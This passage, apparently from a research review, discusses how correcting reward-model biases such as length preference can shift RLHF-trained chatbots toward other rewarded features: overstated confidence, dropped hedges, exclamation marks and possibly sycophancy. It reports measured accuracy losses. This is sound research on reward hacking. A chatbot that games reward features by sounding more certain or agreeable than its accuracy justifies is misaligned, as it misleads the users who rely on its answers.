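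The strength of an edit matters too. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between reward models' preference for a "high confidence" label on an answer and their ability to get that answer right. Removing all of the confidence direction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, whose confidence judgments had been more informative to begin with. Removing half of the direction left the second model's correlation unchanged.

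### How fixing one bias can strengthen another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that training still pushes a chatbot toward high-scoring answers after a feature is removed from the reward. If the chatbot can no longer raise its score by writing more, training may push it toward some other feature that the reward model scores highly. This can happen even if the reward for that other feature stays the same, because features tend to occur together.

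An invented example shows how. Suppose a chatbot's long answers usually contain hedges and its short ones usually don't:

| Type of answer | Share before training |
|---|---|
| Long, with a hedge | 40% |
| Long, plain | 10% |
| Short, with a hedge | 10% |
| Short, plain | 40% |

The reward model gives 1 point for length and 1 point for the absence of a hedge. With a training pressure (β) of 1, the share of long answers rises from 50 to 61 percent, and so does the share of plain answers, those without a hedge. The two biases partly cancel because rewarding length also increases hedging. If the developer removes the point for length, long answers fall to 36 percent, as intended, but plain answers rise to 73 percent, which makes the chatbot sound more certain.

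Lamparth and colleagues found something like this in a real training run. They trained a small Llama model with a reward model, subtracted up to 8 points per 100 tokens, and repeated each setting four times.

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
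| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open factual questions) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, and sycophancy didn't change significantly. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy where they had started, so the penalty caused the damage. The penalty would likely remove hedges. The phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" takes about nine tokens, which lowers the score by 0.7 points at the strongest setting, and reward models tend to score hedges lower anyway.

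This is strong evidence that a length penalty can do harm, but weaker evidence that the harm came from substitution. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points, while accuracy fell by 15. Sounding more certain also doesn't by itself make an answer wrong. The penalty may have been too strong. Fein and colleagues had already used the same reward model as an example of overcorrection, so a further penalty was likely to overcorrect.

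Shinoda and colleagues' results include a small case of substitution that doesn't involve accuracy. With one reward model, a length penalty cut the average answer from 1,538 to 1,194 characters but raised the average number of exclamation marks per answer from 0.50 to 0.66. With CIRM, which targeted both features, the average was 0.49 exclamation marks.

A length penalty might also encourage sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 chatbot replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, presumably because criticism needs explaining. But the training run didn't show a clear increase in sycophancy.

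Ordinary tests of reward models can miss all of this because they use a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that training with the same corrected reward model, whose test scores stay the same, can improve one chatbot, shift another to a new bias and make a third worse overall. Even knowing the true quality of every test answer wouldn't help, because training can lead each chatbot to write answers unlike those in the test. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens.

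Length calibration, for example, reduced the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04 when answers to all prompts were pooled. But training compares answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four newest reward models penalised length after calibration. In three of them, this penalty was stronger than the original bias for or against length.

To detect substitution, a developer has to use the corrected reward to train a chatbot or pick its best answers, then measure other features of those answers as well as their quality. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published correction methods and found none with enough reported results to rule out substitution. For 12 of the methods, researchers had shown better quality after training or selection but hadn't tracked the relevant side effects.

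### Did the chatbots' answers become more accurate?

Few of these studies checked the facts in the answers that people would eventually read. The table shows the main results from those that did.

| Correction | Test | Original reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the length direction, then picking the best of 64 answers | School maths | 62.1% | 62.8% |
| CIRM, average of two chatbots with two reward models each | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 60.1 | 60.5 |
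| Strongest length penalty | TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

Both gains are small. CIRM raised the TruthfulQA score by at most 1 point in three of the four combinations and lowered it in the fourth. The test has only 817 questions, so all of these changes could be chance. In Lamparth and colleagues' tests, length calibration lowered accuracy on school maths by 3.6 points with one of the reward models.

The evidence for gains in accuracy is stronger for reward models. On questions with known answers, Fein and colleagues' edit made these models less likely to reject a correct answer because it contained a hedge. That should help training, but the researchers didn't test this by training a chatbot with the edited scores.

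Researchers used AI judges or other reward models to evaluate committee cleaning, label flipping, reliability weighting and BiasReducer's effect on chatbots, so the gains could reflect more accurate answers or just answers that score well with those models. BiasReducer's effect on style is clearer. When Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen chatbot with it, the chatbot's answers averaged 285 words instead of 331, and an AI judge rated them less padded and less sycophantic. A small Llama chatbot's answers changed in the same way, but the judge rated their quality 4.01 out of 10, compared with 4.02 without BiasReducer.
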